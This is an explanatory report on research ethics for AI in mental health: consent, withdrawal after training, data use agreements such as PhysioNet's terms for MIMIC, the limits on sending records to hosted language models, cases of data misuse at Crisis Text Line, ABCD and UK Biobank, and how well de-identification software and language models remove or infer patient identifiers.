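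The advisory committee concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants. It argued that removing identifiers no longer ensures anonymity. It also objected that boards are not allowed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board reviewing a model that predicts relapse would therefore ignore the chance that insurers will one day use such models against people with schizophrenia. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) still lists the adequacy of these protections for AI development as an issue for policymakers.

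### Tesserae's ban on language models

The people who run a dataset can set a stricter standard than the Common Rule. Tesserae, a project based at the University of Notre Dame, followed American office workers with wearables, a phone app and small Bluetooth transmitters that show when a phone is nearby. It recruited them several years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In December 2025, the project added a notice to its *Data Sharing* page that bars researchers from using large language models on the data because "consent for such tools was not acquired" from participants.

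Researchers can get nearly all of the Tesserae data, including data from wearables, phones and beacons, and survey answers to compare them with. Tesserae withholds locations and raw social media posts. It gives age ranges instead of ages, overall scores instead of answers to individual questions, and daily or other summaries of some measurements. Applicants must work for a non-profit organisation, submit a research proposal and sign a data use agreement. There is also a hand-picked, de-identified collection of social media data, and everyone in it gave a second consent to sharing.

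The reason for the ban determines what would satisfy the objection. Running a model locally meets PhysioNet's concern that online services give outsiders access to MIMIC. It doesn't resolve Tesserae's objection, because participants didn't agree to the use of local models either.

The case for relying on the original consent is that people agree to a purpose and a level of risk, and rarely to a particular statistical method. Researchers don't ask participants for consent again when they switch to a better form of regression. If a researcher runs a language model on a locked-down university computer to look for links between sleep and stress, the purpose is the one participants accepted, no outsider sees the data, and the researcher can delete the model afterwards.

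The case against is that language models bring risks that a participant in 2018 couldn't have considered. A model can memorise a sentence and repeat it to a stranger. It can also be used for purposes unrelated to the study, and its weights can circulate for years. Vee describes a similar shift in *Student Data is the New Oil*. Students had consented to University of Michigan recordings for research and teaching on natural speech, and these later became AI data. Vee doesn't think the original researchers did anything wrong.

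Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different projects. Consent to "research on stress at work" plausibly covers a local model that answers questions about stress at work, but not training a general model for release, because few people would have expected that when they signed. Tesserae's ban is therefore broader than its reason justifies, but it is easy to understand, and no one has to judge each proposed model.

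### Bystanders, relapses and paid students

A phone also collects data about people who never agreed to take part in the study. A call log shows whom the participant rang and when, and a Bluetooth scan can detect the devices of people nearby. Suppose a man in a depression study rings his sister at 2am every night for a week, and his phone then detects hers beside it for three days. Researchers could infer that he was in crisis and that she came to stay. If they can readily identify her, she may count as a human subject. If the app scrambles her number before storing it, she probably doesn't, but her brother's record still shows what she did. Recording only the number of calls and nearby devices would protect her better, though researchers would lose the pattern of who supports whom.

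Capacity, the ability to understand and make a decision, is harder to deal with because it can change during a study. A woman with bipolar disorder may understand a consent form perfectly in March and be manic in June, while her phone keeps recording. The data from June are the most useful to researchers, but she is least able to reconsider taking part at that time. The Common Rule requires additional safeguards for people with impaired capacity and lets a legally authorised representative consent for them, but it has no specific provision for capacity that comes and goes. Researchers could ask her in March what should happen if she becomes ill, then ask after she recovers whether they may keep the data from June.

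Many passive-sensing studies recruit students, who may need the money or want to please a professor. Under the Common Rule, researchers must minimise "coercion or undue influence", and people who refuse to take part must not lose any benefits they are otherwise entitled to. Paying participants for each complete week of data creates a subtler problem. A student who turns off the app because she feels watched during a bad week loses money, and researchers lose data from the weeks they most want to study. They could let participants pause the app for a few days without losing pay.

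A consent form must describe "reasonably foreseeable" risks, so it leaves out risks that nobody foresaw. Participants in a sleep study may have been happy to share when they slept, but a later model might use the same data to infer that they were drinking heavily or about to relapse. The HHS committee asked whether people would feel that such inferences violated their privacy even if nobody knew their names.

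### Withdrawing after a model has been trained

The Common Rule lets participants leave a study at any time. It doesn't give them a general right to make researchers destroy data already collected, although researchers can promise that in the consent form. HIPAA and the GDPR's research exception limit withdrawal in similar ways.

Before a model is trained on the data, a person can withdraw fairly easily if someone still has the key that links her to her record. Without the key, the researchers can't tell which record to delete. They would also have to contact every other team that has a copy of the data.

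The only sure way to remove a record's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model from scratch without that record. This might take minutes for a small model that predicts suicide risk from coded diagnoses, but it could cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

Researchers can plan for withdrawals by dividing the data. For example, they could split 10,000 patients into 20 groups, train a separate model on each group of 500, and average the models' predictions. If one patient withdraws, they retrain only her group's model. The predictions may be worse, however, because each model learns from fewer patients. The method suits small prediction models better than language models that need enormous amounts of text.

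*Machine unlearning* means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. For some simple models, a quick adjustment to the weights provably gives nearly the same result as retraining without that data. For large language models, developers usually rely on approximate methods, such as a little extra training that makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. They can check whether the model still repeats a patient's words, but passing that check doesn't prove that the information is gone, and further training sometimes brings it back. A filter that blocks certain answers doesn't change the weights. None of these methods changes copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded.

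Even when a woman's data is removed completely, the retrained model will usually make almost the same predictions, because it learned the same patterns from thousands of other people. After she withdraws, it can still infer from her late-night typing that she is depressed. The honest course is to tell participants the date training will start and what withdrawing after that date can achieve.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

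Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. In 2016, it told researchers who applied for its data that there would be "no commercial use. Never ever ever." Reierson (2024) reports in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* that the promise had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2017. In January 2018, Crisis Text Line licensed de-identified conversations to Loris.ai, a new company that makes software for customer-service staff. Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris, and the two shared a chief executive. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reported that Loris later advertised that its AI drew on an analysis of "nearly 200 million messages".

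Everyone who texted Crisis Text Line got an automatic reply with a link to its terms, and the organisation maintained that all of them had consented. danah boyd, a technology scholar and member of its board, disagreed. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), she wrote that the terms might contractually permit research, but that she knew "no one would read" them. Texters could have their data deleted by sending a codeword, which counsellors were trained to share if asked.

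After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, the privacy group EPIC (2022) objected that no data-scrubbing technique or term of service could justify making money from people's most vulnerable moments. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asked whether texters would keep texting if a plain message told them that their conversation would help build a customer-support tool. Reierson, a former volunteer, pointed out that the transcripts also contained volunteers' words and that some texters were children.

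Crisis Text Line said in its defence that it had anonymised the data and handled them securely. According to boyd, the board had refused to sell data outright and hoped that a stake in Loris would help pay for the crisis service. She said she voted in favour because Loris might teach more people to handle distress, so that fewer would need a crisis line. She also argued that it would be unethical not to use conversations, even without explicit consent, to train counsellors and identify the texters in most danger.

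Her argument is strong for training counsellors and finding urgent cases, because one person's conversation helps the next person in crisis. It is much weaker for Loris, since better customer service does little for someone who is suicidal. On Loris, boyd came to agree with the critics and wrote that she would not vote for it again.

Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement on 31 January 2022, three days after Politico's report. It said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, that it had asked Loris to delete the data it had received, and that it had added a short summary to the top of its terms. The update did not mention the models Loris had already built. A member of the Federal Communications Commission asked the FTC to investigate the consent practices. Reierson concluded that the organisation's ethical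 standards had always been voluntary.

### What surveys of patients have found

Many patients are willing to share mental-health data for research, but they want a say in it. For *Exploring the Views of Young People* (2025), Dekel, Marchant and colleagues surveyed 1,765 people in Britain aged 16 to 24, of whom 82% had harmed themselves. About 68% strongly agreed that researchers should use mental-health data to learn more about mental illness, and 77% strongly agreed that they should have the right to opt out. They were more protective of their social media, with 39% responding negatively to research on their posts and another 33% accepting it only on certain conditions. The respondents were volunteers, recruited mainly through Facebook and Instagram, and the survey ended in January 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

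Contact with health services seems to make people more willing to share mental-health data. Among those who had harmed themselves, 34% of those who then contacted services were "extremely likely" to share it, compared with 22% of those who hadn't. *Experience of clinical services shapes attitudes to mental health data sharing* (Kirkham, Lawrie and colleagues, 2022) also linked attitudes to experience of services in a survey of 2,187 British health-service users, about half of whom had experienced mental illness.

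Surveys with direct questions about AI have mostly covered health in general. In a South Korean public survey, *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics*, 72.8% of respondents said they would share their medical records for future health AI, and 72.3% would share lifestyle data from phones or wearables. British opinion may be less favourable. *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* (Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues, 2025) cites a government survey in which 20–40% of the public were sceptical of AI in health research. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, 49.3% of about 500 American adults thought AI might benefit mental-health care, but people who think so may not want to supply the data for it.

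None of these figures measures how many psychiatric patients would let a company train a language model on their therapy notes. General willingness is also not the same as consent, since a patient who would probably have agreed may still resent finding out afterwards that their notes were used.

### The case for not asking

The strongest practical reason to use records without consent is to avoid selection bias, the distortion that occurs when the people in a dataset differ from those who are missing. *Defining the Social Licence of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Pierce, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) explains that concern about this bias grew as consent requirements spread. It also notes that health AI performs worse for groups missing from its training data. If people with paranoia refuse more often than people with mild anxiety, a model trained only on those who agreed will work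 worst for some of the sickest patients.

Dekel and colleagues' results suggest that the bias is real, because willingness to share differed between people who had contacted services and people who hadn't. But waiving consent would not fix that gap, because someone who never sought help for self-harm has no hospital record of it. If an ethics board allows it, researchers can measure some of the bias by comparing basic statistics, such as age and diagnosis, for the patients who agreed and those who refused.

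The other argument is public benefit. A model that recognises suicide risk earlier could save lives, while the harm to each patient in a well-protected dataset may be very small. Pierce and colleagues report that bioethicists widely accept use without consent in some circumstances, but only with a strong ethical justification, and that nobody has settled how much public benefit is enough. That matters because an organisation can claim public benefit even for customer-service software, which Crisis Text Line's board described as a way to spread empathy.

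Reierson replies that waiving consent can damage people's trust in the services that care for them. That damage would be serious in psychiatry, where a patient who fears that strangers will read the notes may not mention the suicidal thoughts the model is supposed to find.

An opt-out answers much of this objection, and usually keeps more people in the data than asking everyone to sign up. It works only if patients know about it, and a link in an automatic reply is not enough to inform someone in crisis. South London and Maudsley combines an opt-out with a patient-led committee that reviews each project. This is a reasonable substitute for individual consent when researchers study de-identified notes inside the trust, but a much weaker one when a company wants to take the notes away and sell what it builds from them, because the patients bear the risk and the benefit to other patients is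 less certain.

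## What do data use agreements forbid, and how are they enforced?

Even when patients have consented, or an ethics board has waived consent, a researcher who wants a copy of the patients' records usually has to sign a data use agreement with the *custodian*, the organisation that holds the data and decides who gets them. An agreement can forbid things that no statute forbids. Some widely used agreements don't mention AI, so custodians have had to decide how a promise not to share data applies when the recipient is a chatbot.

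### The terms HIPAA requires

For a limited data set, like the one the Illinois clinic might send to a university, HIPAA requires an agreement that sets out who may receive the data and how they may use it. The recipient must also agree to protect the data, report misuse, hold its agents to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients. Hospitals can add to this minimum. UW Medicine's *Data Use Agreement for Use with University of Washington Recipients* is a template for researchers elsewhere in the university, so even a computer scientist there has to sign a contract with her own university's hospitals. She must report any unauthorised use in writing within five working days, let UW Medicine audit her, and return or destroy the data when the agreement ends. She needs another agreement to use the data for a different purpose.

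UW Medicine also requires a security review before anyone uses its patient data with a language model or other AI algorithm. The lead researcher has to meet the senior staff responsible for information security, health records and research computing. Both requirements apply even to de-identified data, for which HIPAA requires no agreement.

### The PhysioNet agreement, clause by clause

Every user of MIMIC-IV, the collection of Boston hospital records, has to accept PhysioNet's agreement, which has ten short clauses. The law doesn't require these conditions, because MIMIC-IV is also de-identified.

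**Identification.** The user promises not to attempt to identify any person or institution in the data. An attempt breaks the agreement even if it fails, and security researchers trying to show that the de-identification is weak are not exempt. The user must also take "reasonable and prudent care" not to reveal anyone's identity in a paper or talk. Quoting a note about a brother who hit his mother at Easter could reveal an identity even if no one is named.

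The user may not share access to the data "with anyone else". A doctoral student can't use her supervisor's copy, even if they work in the same office. She has to apply for her own access.

The user must take reasonable care to keep the data physically and electronically secure, but the clause doesn't specify encryption or any other method. An encrypted laptop in a locked office would probably be enough, while a folder open to the whole department would not.

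A user who finds anything in the data that might identify a person or institution, such as a surname that the de-identification software missed, must promptly email PhysioNet to say where it is. No clause expressly requires the user to report a stolen laptop, although HIPAA's terms for a limited data set would.

The agreement permits only "lawful use in scientific research", and applicants must describe their general purpose. It doesn't exclude company employees. A drug company's scientist could use MIMIC to study which patients relapse, but using it to improve a product for sale is much harder to defend as scientific research. The matching licence, from PhysioNet (2026), requires users to keep their training in research ethics and HIPAA up to date.

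Anyone who openly publishes results must also put the code that produced them in a repository open to other researchers. Other approved users can then check the findings by running the code on the same records. This requirement creates a risk because researchers sometimes upload data with their code by mistake.

Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the user's obligations continue afterwards. The clauses set no date for deleting the data and no penalty for breaking the agreement.

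### Why sending a record to a hosted model counts as sharing

Suppose a MIMIC user pastes a discharge note into ChatGPT and asks whether the patient was suicidal. This sends the note to OpenAI's servers, which have to hold the text while the model processes it. OpenAI has not signed the agreement for that note, and the researcher can't control what happens to the company's copies. Although she wanted an answer from software and not from a person, she has still given a company the means to read the note.

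The HBCD Study (2025), an NIH-funded study of child development, limits access to people listed on an active agreement and warns that entering data into ChatGPT would leak the data to people who aren't listed. NSHAP's *AI Policy Statement* (2026), from an American survey of older people's health and social lives, treats uploading data to a public language model as redistribution, on the grounds that whatever users enter is kept and can be used for any purpose, including training. That claim is too broad, since some companies offer settings or contracts that rule out training, but a researcher using a personal account may not have changed the setting.

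Hosted language models give researchers less control than the servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft on which they already store restricted data. PhysioNet, for example, lets people work on MIMIC in the cloud. On a rented server, the researcher usually chooses the software, decides who can log in and deletes the files, whereas the company providing a hosted model runs its own software on the text and decides what to record. The difference is one of degree, and a hosted model under a strict contract might be about as safe as a rented server. ICPSR (2024), a large archive of social-science data at the University of Michigan, accordingly permits language models that meet its criteria for retaining users' data or that run inside a secure network.

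Some restrictions cover even data that are easy to get. In March 2026, the MIDUS survey of Americans' health in midlife began requiring people who download its public-use files to agree not to upload them to ChatGPT, Claude or similar services that don't guarantee confidentiality or deletion, according to ICPSR's *Using AI with MIDUS, NSHAP, Add Health and Other NACDA-hosted Data*. This can't add much privacy, because the custodian had already judged the files safe enough for public use. The rule makes more sense as a way to keep survey answers out of companies' training data.

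### PhysioNet's guidance in 2023 and 2025

PhysioNet first advised MIMIC users about language models in April 2023. It told them not to send data to ChatGPT or through OpenAI's own API, and suggested Microsoft's Azure service, Amazon Bedrock, Gemini through Google's cloud platform, or Anthropic's Claude instead. Google didn't launch Gemini until that December, so the guidance was edited after it first appeared.

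The reasons given in the guidance concerned training and human review. On Bedrock, a researcher could fine-tune a private copy of a model without her data going back into the original. Google did not use Gemini prompts for training, and Anthropic did not use Claude prompts for training by default or routinely let staff read them. Microsoft's form for opting out of human review let users select as a reason that their data agreement did not allow them to let Microsoft check the data for abuse. The guidance did not discuss how long each company would keep the text.

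The main requirement in PhysioNet's September 2025 notice is *zero data retention*, which means that a company providing an outside service keeps no copy of the text once it has produced the answer. Researchers must also verify that the service doesn't train on the data or let people review them. PhysioNet warns that a service advertised as having zero retention may still fall short because of its internal logging or caching (keeping temporary copies to save time). If researchers can't fully verify what a service does, they shouldn't use it. PhysioNet endorses no service and makes researchers responsible for complying.

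The notice is confusing because it repeats that the agreement prohibits sending data through APIs, then sets conditions for using them. Most plausibly, PhysioNet tolerates a hosted model if the researcher has verified all of those conditions. But researchers can't inspect a company's logs, even if they can read its contract, so on a strict reading almost no hosted model qualifies. Anyone who needs one would be wise to get PhysioNet's answer in writing first.

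PhysioNet had good reason to stop recommending services, because a list of approved companies goes out of date. For example, it had described Claude as not training on prompts by default, which stopped being true of consumer accounts when Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025. A user who relied on the old guidance and pasted notes into a personal account could have broken the agreement without realising it.

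A researcher who runs a model locally doesn't have to verify anyone's retention policy. This satisfies PhysioNet's terms, but Tesserae bans language models even when they run locally. The computers needed are expensive, and many leading models can't be run locally because their developers don't release the weights.

### Commercial use, redistribution and quotation

StudentSADD is a dataset for research on using phones to screen college students for depression and suicidal thoughts. The licence in Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *StudentSADD Dataset* forbids "any commercial use", a clearer limit than PhysioNet's "scientific research". A start-up plainly can't use the data to train a screening app that it sells. But the licence doesn't define "commercial", so it is less clear whether a professor may publish a method developed with the data and license it to a company two years later.

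The university also forbids users to give the database "or parts of it" to any third party, so sending even one student's record to a model hosted by a third party would break the licence. Unlike PhysioNet's notice, this licence has no exception for services that don't retain the data.

The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) releases data from its archive only if both the researcher and the researcher's employer accept its terms, which make both responsible for participants' privacy and the confidentiality of their data (NIMH, 2026). Including the employer gives the archive more leverage, because a university can discipline a researcher who might ignore a letter from the archive.

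Rules on quotation matter in language model research because readers can't easily judge a model's mistake without seeing the text it misread. StudentSADD's licence allows researchers to use data as illustrations in papers and talks if they protect the students' identities. UW Medicine forbids publishing results for individual patients, and the HBCD Study requires at least ten participants in any group that researchers report. PhysioNet doesn't ban quotation, but users must take care not to reveal anyone's identity. The safest way to explain an error is often to invent a note that poses the same difficulty.

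Worcester Polytechnic Institute can change StudentSADD's terms at any time, and users then have to sign the new version to keep using the data. A team could therefore start a project under a licence that doesn't mention AI and find a ban like Tesserae's in the next version.

### Comparing a hosted model with a local one

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a leading hosted model recognises depression better than one the team can run itself. The team holds 400 students' written answers, each with a depression questionnaire score, under terms like StudentSADD's.

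The team may run the local model on all 400 answers and compare its judgments with the scores. It may publish the model's accuracy, its own code and instructions, and a few answers that don't identify anyone, but not a file of the model's outputs if they repeat what the students wrote. Whether the team may release the new weights if it also fine-tunes the model is a separate question, and NIH has its own limits on this for generative models.

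The team is not allowed to send the answers to the hosted model, even under a zero-retention contract. It could ask the custodian to change the licence, but that might take months or fail. If it were using MIMIC notes instead, it could argue that a verified zero-retention service met PhysioNet's conditions, but it would bear the risk of being wrong.

The team could instead test the hosted model on public forum posts about depression. If the local model were right about 78% of the students and the hosted model about 86% of the forum posts, the hosted model might be better, or the posts might be easier because people on a depression forum often state their diagnosis. The hosted model may also have seen the posts in training. Running both models on the posts would make the comparison fair, but it would show how accurate they are on forum posts, not on students' answers to a researcher.

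If many teams face the same choice, local models will be tested on restricted clinical records and hosted models mostly on public or invented text. Independent researchers would then have the least evidence about some of the models that patients and doctors use most. A hospital with a suitable contract can test a hosted model on its own patients, but an outside team may not be able to repeat the test. It is hard to know whether this difference in testing makes hosted models look better or worse than they are. Custodians could reduce the problem by vetting one hosted service and letting every approved user run tests there, though they would have to keep checking that service's terms.

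### NIH's draft Controlled-Access Data Policy

Agreements differ partly because each custodian writes its own. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, wants a common minimum for the studies it supports. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed to require controlled access for 11 types of human data:

- personal identifiers that are linked to each other or to other sensitive data
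- locations accurate to within 1,000 metres
- biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints
- four types of molecular data, including genomic data
- personal health data
- personal financial data
- individual participants' data from clinical trials
- images of the face or head, including brain scans

Under NIH's draft policy, personal health data include symptoms, psychological and behavioural histories, and exercise logs, so the policy would cover most research on mental health. NIH took most of the policy's data types from the Justice Department's rule on bulk data but left out that rule's size thresholds. A study that tracks 40 students' moods and locations would therefore fall under NIH's policy, although it is far too small for the Justice Department's rule.

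Researchers could share these data openly only if participants have explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution has found that it poses very low risk, or if federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises it. Data shared before the policy takes effect could stay where they are, although someone should still assess the risk.

The repository would have to review each request before granting it, check the applicant's identity and restrict sharing with the countries in the Justice Department's rule. It would also have to meet a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171. A website that only asks users to register or gives them non-binding guidance would not qualify.

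FABBS objected strongly to the draft in its *Public Comment from the Federation of Associations in Behavioral & Brain Sciences* (2026), written on behalf of 34 scientific societies. It argued that the draft would cover almost all human data from NIH-funded research and protect all of it in the same way. A participant's height would need the same security as a phone number, and the draft doesn't distinguish between identified and de-identified data. FABBS warned that smaller universities may not be able to afford the security standard's 110 controls. Some researchers might recruit fewer participants to cover the cost, and students who depend on existing data might lose access to them. FABBS proposed tiers of security based on risk.

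NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 responses. Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor who helps lead a large study of children's brains, supported protecting participants but called the security standard "disproportionately burdensome". She noted that it was written for government information that could affect national security. Lucina Uddin, a researcher at UCLA, thought the standard would effectively prevent scientists at poorer institutions from sharing data.

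FABBS is right that height and a phone number need different protection, and tiers would be a sensible way to provide it. Its argument that existing safeguards are enough is weaker, because researchers have broken agreements that had those safeguards. But stricter computer security might not have stopped them, since some had permission to use the data. The draft would probably put more behavioural data under agreements that rule out most hosted models.

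NIH has not adopted the policy. The comment period closed on 18 March 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, describes the proposals as still under consideration.

### How custodians find violations

A custodian can end a researcher's access, ban the institution, complain to the employer or sue for breach of contract. Patients have less power because they didn't sign the agreement. Any sanction depends on somebody discovering the violation, which is difficult once a researcher has downloaded the data. For example, if a MIMIC user pastes a note into ChatGPT, PhysioNet has no direct way of seeing it.

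In *Human Genomic Data* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NIH had no procedures for comprehensively monitoring whether researchers followed its rules on genomic data. NIH also did not proactively check specific requirements such as encryption. Between July 2018 and May 2024, NIH confirmed that some researchers had done work outside their approved request, or for-profit research where the terms forbade it. NIH also confirmed cases in which unapproved people had gained access to the data or identifiers had remained in it. It learned of these violations from researchers' progress updates, their own reports or whistleblowers, so it may have missed violations that nobody mentioned.

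In September 2025, NIH set security standards for its controlled-access repositories, which had to comply fully from 25 February 2026. The standards include logging, audits and checks on users' identities. GAO now lists its recommendation on monitoring as implemented, which means NIH has adopted procedures but doesn't show that researchers now break the rules less often. GAO's finding also concerned genomic data, so it doesn't measure how well NIH oversees psychiatric notes or phone data.

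### The ABCD Study

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 10,000 American children for about ten years, collecting brain scans, genetic data and answers about their mental health. In January 2026, McIntire reported in the New York Times article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* that fringe researchers had used children's data from ABCD and an earlier study in Philadelphia to argue that white people are intellectually superior. Derrington adds in *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust* that the group analysed the data on home computers.

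The ABCD Study's leaders wrote in *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth* that Bryan Pesta had given NIH misleading information to obtain the data, used them for purposes outside his approved application, and shared them with an unauthorised person. NIH barred him from ABCD and other study data. According to the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, NIH notified his institution when it discovered the misuse, and an investigation confirmed it.

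The leaders dispute the Times's report that Pesta published 16 articles with ABCD data. They say he published none, and that the person he gave the data to posted the material. They also stress that nobody obtained names, addresses or birth dates. They had not publicised early reports because they saw the problem as one of interpretation rather than data protection, and did not want to spread false claims that could hurt participants.

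That defence is too narrow. The study's leaders say Pesta gave the data to someone who had no right to them, which is what a ban on sharing is meant to prevent. Families had also agreed to have their children's data collected for research on healthy development, and removing names did not restrict the data to that purpose. SRCD, a society of child-development researchers, wrote to NIH with the support of more than 160 members, asking for stronger protection and more accountability to the families. The study's leaders say NIH has since added safeguards and requires training in responsible data use.

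Reviewing applications may not catch an applicant who lies. NIH could confirm Pesta's identity and still not know what he planned to do.

### UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers and shares de-identified records with researchers worldwide. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed to warn it that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its oversight committee's report, UK Biobank (2026), describes three listings that appeared to offer participants' records. One advertised data on all 500,000 people, including their diagnosis codes.

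Hospitals in China told UK Biobank how two of the leaks had happened. At one hospital, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to copy the data. At another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The source of the third listing is still unclear. The committee warned that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts and had little chance to verify them.

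Since 2024, UK Biobank had made most researchers work on its own online platform, where they were allowed to download results but not participants' records. Nobody checked whether a file labelled as results really contained results. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the records to export them.

Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments intervened. UK Biobank believes that no data were sold, although a contractor working for it obtained an extract from one listing. It says it knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation. It banned the institutions behind the three listings and reported the incident to Britain's data protection regulator, whose criminal investigators are examining whether a third party committed an offence. By 22 May, 276 participants had asked to withdraw, and 158 of them had confirmed their request.

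UK Biobank also closed the platform to everyone, which stopped the work of thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong. Some feared they would miss thesis or grant deadlines.

The listings also drew attention to older copies of the data. Before the change in 2024, UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download records on condition that they deleted them when their projects ended. Around 700 institutions whose agreements have expired have not confirmed that they did so. They may have deleted the records without confirming it, but UK Biobank can't tell without checking. Researchers have also posted participants' records on GitHub, a website for sharing code, usually by accident when a journal required them to publish their analysis. PhysioNet's clause on publishing code creates the same risk for MIMIC.

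UK Biobank is now enforcing its old agreements by restricting access to its platform. Collins (2026) announced in *UKB-RAP* that the platform would reopen in phases from September 2026, but only to researchers and institutions that had completed their training and reports and deleted the data from finished projects. At first, nobody would be able to download results. Staff would later check a limited number of files by hand, and software would take over by early 2027. The oversight committee said that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. The reopening was still under way in December, when the University of Manchester invited researchers to a briefing on what they could take off the platform (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

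## Can patients be identified from notes with the names removed?

De-identification matters most when a data use agreement fails, because someone who buys or finds a leaked file has not agreed to any restrictions. Software may miss an identifier, such as the surname of the patient's brother, although better software can catch it. Even if the software removes every identifier it should, the story in the note may still reveal who the patient is, and preventing that requires changing the story.

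A *linkage attack* identifies someone by matching details in a nameless record to the same details in a list that has names. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made the method famous by using public records to find the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a dataset without names. In 2000 she estimated that sex, birth date and ZIP code together single out 87% of Americans, a higher figure than the "more than half" in HHS's guidance. According to *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), her findings directly influenced HIPAA's Safe Harbor list. The attack used to be harder on notes than on the tables Sweeney used, because the useful details in a note are scattered through its sentences instead of sorted into columns, but language models can now pick them out.

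### What de-identification software misses

Researchers judge the software by its recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of identifiers that the software removes, and *precision* is the share of what it removes that was an identifier. Software with low recall exposes patients, while software with low precision deletes text that researchers need. To calculate either measure, people first have to mark the identifiers by hand.

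Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested how well eight language models and several older programs found identifiers in 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. Annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. The most accurate model overall, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a recall (the share of identifiers found) of 96.0%. TiDE, a program built for the task at Stanford, reached 75.9%, although it ran without the list of patients' real names and numbers that it normally receives.

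The model found 96% of the identifiers but left 211 in the notes, or about two per note. Of these, 61 were local expressions, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. When the researchers added such categories to the model's instructions, it caught 48 of the 61, but they had drawn the categories from the same notes.

The annotators had missed some of these expressions too. An expert re-marked the ten notes on which people and models disagreed most, and the model's recall on those notes fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. Published recall figures can therefore be too high because the annotators overlooked something. But recall also counts every miss equally. A recipient rarely learns anything new from a hospital's abbreviation, since everyone who uses MIMIC knows which hospital the data came from, but a surname can identify the patient at once.

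Recall can fall sharply when a hospital uses software trained on notes from elsewhere. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained models on referral letters from Alberta and tested them on discharge summaries from the Boston hospital. Recall fell from 90% to 64% for one language model, Qwen-7B, and from 97% to 85% for another, Llama-8B. For BERT, an older and much smaller model, it fell only from 99% to 98%.

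Some patients are also less well protected than others. BERT trained on notes with American names, addresses and phone numbers found only 77% of Spanish-style identifiers and 75% of Bengali-style ones. Zambare and colleagues raised both figures above 99% by training it on more varied examples, so a hospital that checks for this problem can fix it.

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compares free tools for finding identifiers in two collections of Boston notes, in which realistic fake identifiers had replaced the real ones. A model from Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania found 96% of the identifiers in nursing notes but 74% in discharge summaries. Nearly all of its misses in the summaries were invented names that Burkin had inserted where the original type of identifier was unclear, so the drop might have been smaller with real names.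 Burkin also cites an earlier test in which a model trained on other notes found 39% of the names in the nursing notes, while programs that look words up in lists found 97%.

Burkin's own toolkit adds a language model that runs on a single workstation, so the hospital doesn't have to send its notes to anyone. It found 98.9% of the identifiers in the nursing notes and 95.3% in the summaries, but almost half of the items it removed from the nursing notes weren't identifiers.

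British results are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* tested nine models on 3,650 records from a UK hospital group. Microsoft's Azure service performed almost as well as clinicians, but smaller language models often removed too much or added text that wasn't in the record.

### Errors that change the medical facts

Removing the wrong word can change what a note means. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 mistaken removals or changes by each of three programs in two collections of notes. Between 14 and 89 of the 500 altered a clinically relevant fact in the Alberta letters, and between 252 and 444 did so in the Boston summaries. Physicians judged that most of these changes could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

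These are shares of the programs' mistakes, not of all the text, but a single mistake can matter a lot. In one example, a program deleted "stop" from "stop smoking". If it deleted "stopped" from "stopped the lithium", a model trained on the note might learn that a patient in crisis was still taking the drug.

### Predicting who the patient is from the rest of the note

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model could identify patients from the text that remains after software de-identifies their notes. They argue that this text still contains medical facts and everyday details, and that both depend on who the patient is. In their example, a patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer that she is a woman and probably lives in a wealthy area, even if the note gives no birth date or ZIP code.

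The researchers collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and removed identifiers with a free program called Philter. They then trained BERT to predict six facts from each note:

- the patient's sex
- the patient's borough, or "other" for people outside the city's five
- the year of the note, from 2012 to 2021
- the month of the note
- whether the patient's area had an income above or below the median
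- whether the patient had public or private insurance

Researchers trained a separate copy of BERT to predict each of six facts about a patient, then tested each copy on patients it had not seen. All six copies beat random guessing, even when trained on only 1,000 notes. The copy that predicted the patient's sex was right more than 99.7% of the time.

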